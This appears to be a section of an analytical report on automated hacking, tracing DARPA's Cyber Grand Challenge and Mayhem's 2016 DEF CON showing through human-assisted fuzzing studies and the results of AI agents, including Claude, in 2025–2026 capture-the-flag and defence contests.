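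The same is true of the human teams just above Mayhem. An idle team could also have reached Samurai's 73,368 under some of these assumptions, but that is no reason to conclude that Samurai's players did nothing for three days. Mayhem's exploit against LEGIT_00004 and PPP's use of Mayhem's patches are better evidence of its ability than its total score.

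## How security researchers read the result, and how their readings have held up

Mike Walker, who ran the CGC for DARPA, had prepared people for Mayhem to finish last. In DARPA's announcement he called its entry a first step that was about "lighting a spark", and said he would be watching the technology that followed. He hoped automation would someday give defenders "a chance at a fair fight" against attackers. He said this before the first round, so he was not judging how Mayhem played. The organisers later praised Mayhem for pulling ahead of human teams many times, but they were describing only that weekend.

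In 2018, Brumley wrote that the scores showed Mayhem was "competitive". The scores are weak support for this, because the scoring formula gave points to idle teams and kept all the teams' scores close together. How later machines performed is a better test of the optimistic view.

### What people had that Mayhem lacked

Brumley's article also tries to explain why the humans won. He credits people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scalability. By precision he means keeping exact track of a complicated program state, as Mayhem did with the bug that PPP could not exploit. Hackers use intuition to spot the parts of a program that look tricky enough to deserve attention. A machine has to make up for its lack of intuition by trying many things quickly.

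Brumley's example of creativity is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A person can invent a new class of attack, while a machine would look for it only after somebody had programmed it to, although it could then check all the software in the world. To show the value of scale, he says Mayhem's trial on Debian Linux cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit, and contrasts this with the $145,000 that Loki won for three exploits. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the $145,000 was a prize rather than a cost, and Chrome is a much harder target than the average Debian program.

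Ned, who worked on Mayhem and played for PPP, gave Vamosi a similar account. He said a machine recognises a bug only because a person has specified that some signal, such as a particular kind of crash, indicates one. Turning the bug into an exploit is messier, and the techniques change every year, so people have to keep the machine up to date. This account fits Mayhem well, but Brumley wrote about machines in general.

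### Too harsh a test, or too kind

Rebert told Vamosi that the contest was "not an entirely fair comparison due to technical issues", chiefly the swapped traffic, but immediately added that the outcome was maybe fair because machines are not very flexible. Ned said nobody got a clear picture of how Mayhem would have done on equal terms, adding, "to this day, I don't know." Tyler blamed the difficulty of the programs as well as the technical faults.

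Mayhem would probably have struggled even without the faults. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) write that the CGC systems at DEF CON could not easily understand the logic of some programs, and so could not produce the inputs needed to put them into an insecure state. Their evidence presumably comes from Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, which had people beside it to work around the swapped traffic. Correct recordings would have given Mayhem more examples of sensible input but would not have helped it understand them.

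One could also complain that the contest was made too easy for Mayhem. Hernandez says the organisers "had to tailor the game" so that the machine could play more easily. She did not conclude that Mayhem's score was worthless, but a sceptic could, given how many points an idle team would have earned.

This argument is sound about the score, but it does not account for the zero-byte exploit or the patches that PPP chose to run. The choice of programs also favoured the humans. To find out how much a format adapted to machines helps them, one would want to see them compete in contests without such adaptations.

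### People and machines together

Shellphish, which used Mechanical Phish alongside its human players, finished tenth of fifteen. Vamosi wonders whether this means that hybrid teams have little advantage. Rebert thinks such results are hard to interpret, because a hybrid team may do well "because the people are good" or because the system is. Tenth place is consistent with either a useful machine on a middling team or a useless one on a good team. To find out which, Shellphish would have had to play the same contest again without its machine.

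The HaCRS ("human-assisted cyber reasoning system") experiment did something like that in the laboratory. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues took 85 CGC programs that a person could use by typing text, and ran Mechanical Phish's bug-finding tools on them with and without human help. The help came from non-hackers: just over 300 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and five computer science undergraduates. The researchers spent about $2,000 on the Mechanical Turk workers.

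Each helper got a short description of a program, records of earlier sessions with it, and a list of messages the program could print but had not yet printed. The helper's job was to make the program do something new. The fuzzer then started from what the helper had typed.

| Who or what looked for bugs | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0 | 47% |
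| Mechanical Turk workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

On their own, people reached slightly more of the code than the fuzzer did but crashed almost nothing. They were useful because they gave the fuzzer good inputs to start from. One program took pizza orders and required the customer to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automated tools reached 19% of its code, while people reached 52%. Another program stored song lyrics, rejected certain words and opened with a depressing message. That message prompted people to type words the program rejected. An hour of fuzzing found the flaw when it started from their inputs, but not when it started from machine-generated ones.

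Brumley had written that brute force is effective once a person has an intuition about where to look, and the HaCRS results support this. However, the people in the HaCRS experiment had no intuition about security and relied on everyday knowledge, such as how to order a pizza. The number of crashed programs rose 55%, from 36 to 56, but the gain may be smaller on other software because the researchers chose programs with text that people could read. They also counted crashes, which are easier to get than exploits.

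### Language models enter human contests

Language models already have much of this everyday knowledge because they learn from huge amounts of text. During 2025 Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests designed mainly for people. Two belonged to the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams protect a network against attackers supplied by the organisers. The other five were jeopardy-style, and none of the seven used the attack-defence format.

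| Contest in 2025 | Format | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, February | Defence only | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, March | Jeopardy-style | 32 of 41 problems, 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | Jeopardy-style | 19 of 20 problems, 30th of 161 teams |
| CCDC western regional, March | Defence only | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF, April | Jeopardy-style | No problems solved |
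| DEF CON qualifier, April | Jeopardy-style | No problems solved |
| Airbnb, June | Jeopardy-style | 15 of 30 problems, 39th of about 180 teams |

About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. The failure in the DEF CON qualifier matters more here, because teams normally have to qualify for the finals, which Mayhem entered by invitation.

These results partly support the sceptic. The contest in which Claude solved 19 of 20 problems consisted mostly of cryptography and working out what compiled programs do, and an agent (a language model that can run tools by itself) can do both on its own computer. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that four of the seven agents in an evaluation of that contest solved 19 problems. In a broader contest, also on Hack The Box, the best of the same agents solved 20 of 62 and came 859th. The defence results also need qualifying.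 In the CCDC qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, and in the regional, Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

They also support Rebert's complaint, since set-up problems continued to lower machines' rankings. At the Hack The Box event, the researcher in charge of Claude was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that it would otherwise have come 22nd. In the CCDC regional, Claude never logged on to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium. The fish were drawn in text characters, which filled up the limited amount of text that Claude could process at once. Software then summarized that text for a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it was supposed to log on. A person would have ignored the fish, just as PPP's players read the swapped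 traffic in reverse.

Walker's idea that automation would be strongest at the start fits Claude better than it fits Mayhem. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 problems in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days.

The best support for his larger hope, for automated defence, came from the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which was again for machines only. DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the flaws planted in the test software, up from 37% in the previous year's semifinal. Shapira counts 54 of 63 flaws found, and working patches for 43, in more than 54 million lines of real open-source code. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and a patch took about 45 minutes on average. The finalists also had language models, so Mayhem's methods don't fully explain these results. But Shapira notes that the strongest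 current systems still run fuzzers and symbolic executors, with a language model choosing among the tools and interpreting what they find.

Human teams used AI at the DEF CON finals that August. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), players solved two of the problems with major help from language models, which were little help on the rest.

### The contests of 2026

BSidesSF, a conference in San Francisco, holds a jeopardy-style contest with easy to medium problems. Only the winning team came close to solving all of them in 2025, but sixteen teams did in 2026. Include Security reports that the top ten had fully automated the work, so most problems were solved within minutes of release. The company's player, who had competed alone and come fifth in 2025, gave Claude a one-line instruction for each problem and steered it occasionally. The player would have expected to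 come about 75th without AI.

The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models on each problem at once, while another model passed useful findings between them. Shapira reports that it solved all 52 problems and placed first of 688 teams, although 15 others had the same score. Veria Labs and its rivals entered as human teams, but the top teams had built AI systems that solved the problems for them.

Ned had told Vamosi that contests like these could be "dramatically more automated" but that hobby players had little incentive to do the work. By 2026, automating them took much less effort. Include Security's player used a $100-a-month subscription, which lasted just long enough for the contest.

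BSidesSF also counts against Brumley's general claim about machines, because nobody had to give Claude a list of flaws to look for. BSidesSF is weaker evidence about creativity, because many easy problems are small variations on ones with published solutions. *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs*, which Shapira summarises, tested agents on 30 new web application problems, and the best agent solved 19. No agent recognised the kind of flaw in seven of the problems, and agents recognised the flaw but failed to exploit it in only four. Ned remembers that Mayhem's trouble in 2016 was more with the exploits.

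The nearest recent parallel to Mayhem's appearance came in July 2026 at Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. The Korea Times (2026) describes an autonomous "AI Hacker", built by the Korean university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum, that took part as a special guest. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), reported from the hall, puts it seventh at one point on the first day. It finished 18th. *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026) says 20 teams had qualified for the final, so the AI beat only two or three of them. The Korea Times mentions both puzzles and patching, so it is unclear whether the format was jeopardy-style or attack-defence.

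In *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) interprets the AI entrant's 18th place as a sign that AI still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But 유 also says that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. If so, the result compares one unaided AI system with human teams that were using AI themselves. Mayhem's opponents in 2016 had some automated tools, but none as capable.

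Rebert's question about hybrids came up again in another 2026 contest held by Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. The strongest players were the most likely to use them, so a high place might reflect the players rather than the agents. Figures that Shapira gives for an earlier Hack The Box contest also suggest this. Teams with AI solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.7.

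A team called Blue Water won the DEF CON finals in August 2026 with 578,103 points, against 454,797 for the second team. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, describes problems that used a programming language made of bird emoji and an invented computer architecture. The group that set the problems included PPP, the winner in 2016. Experienced players had told Include Security that models did worst where there was little documentation or training data, and these problems seem to have had little of either.

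Georgia Tech does not mention whether the teams used AI. Most probably did, since it was already common elsewhere, but how much it contributed is unknown. It is also unclear whether any machine has entered the finals as its own team since Mayhem.

In April 2026 Include Security still thought that AI could not solve most DEF CON problems by itself. Both that judgement and the Codegate result may already be out of date. On 2 December Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.
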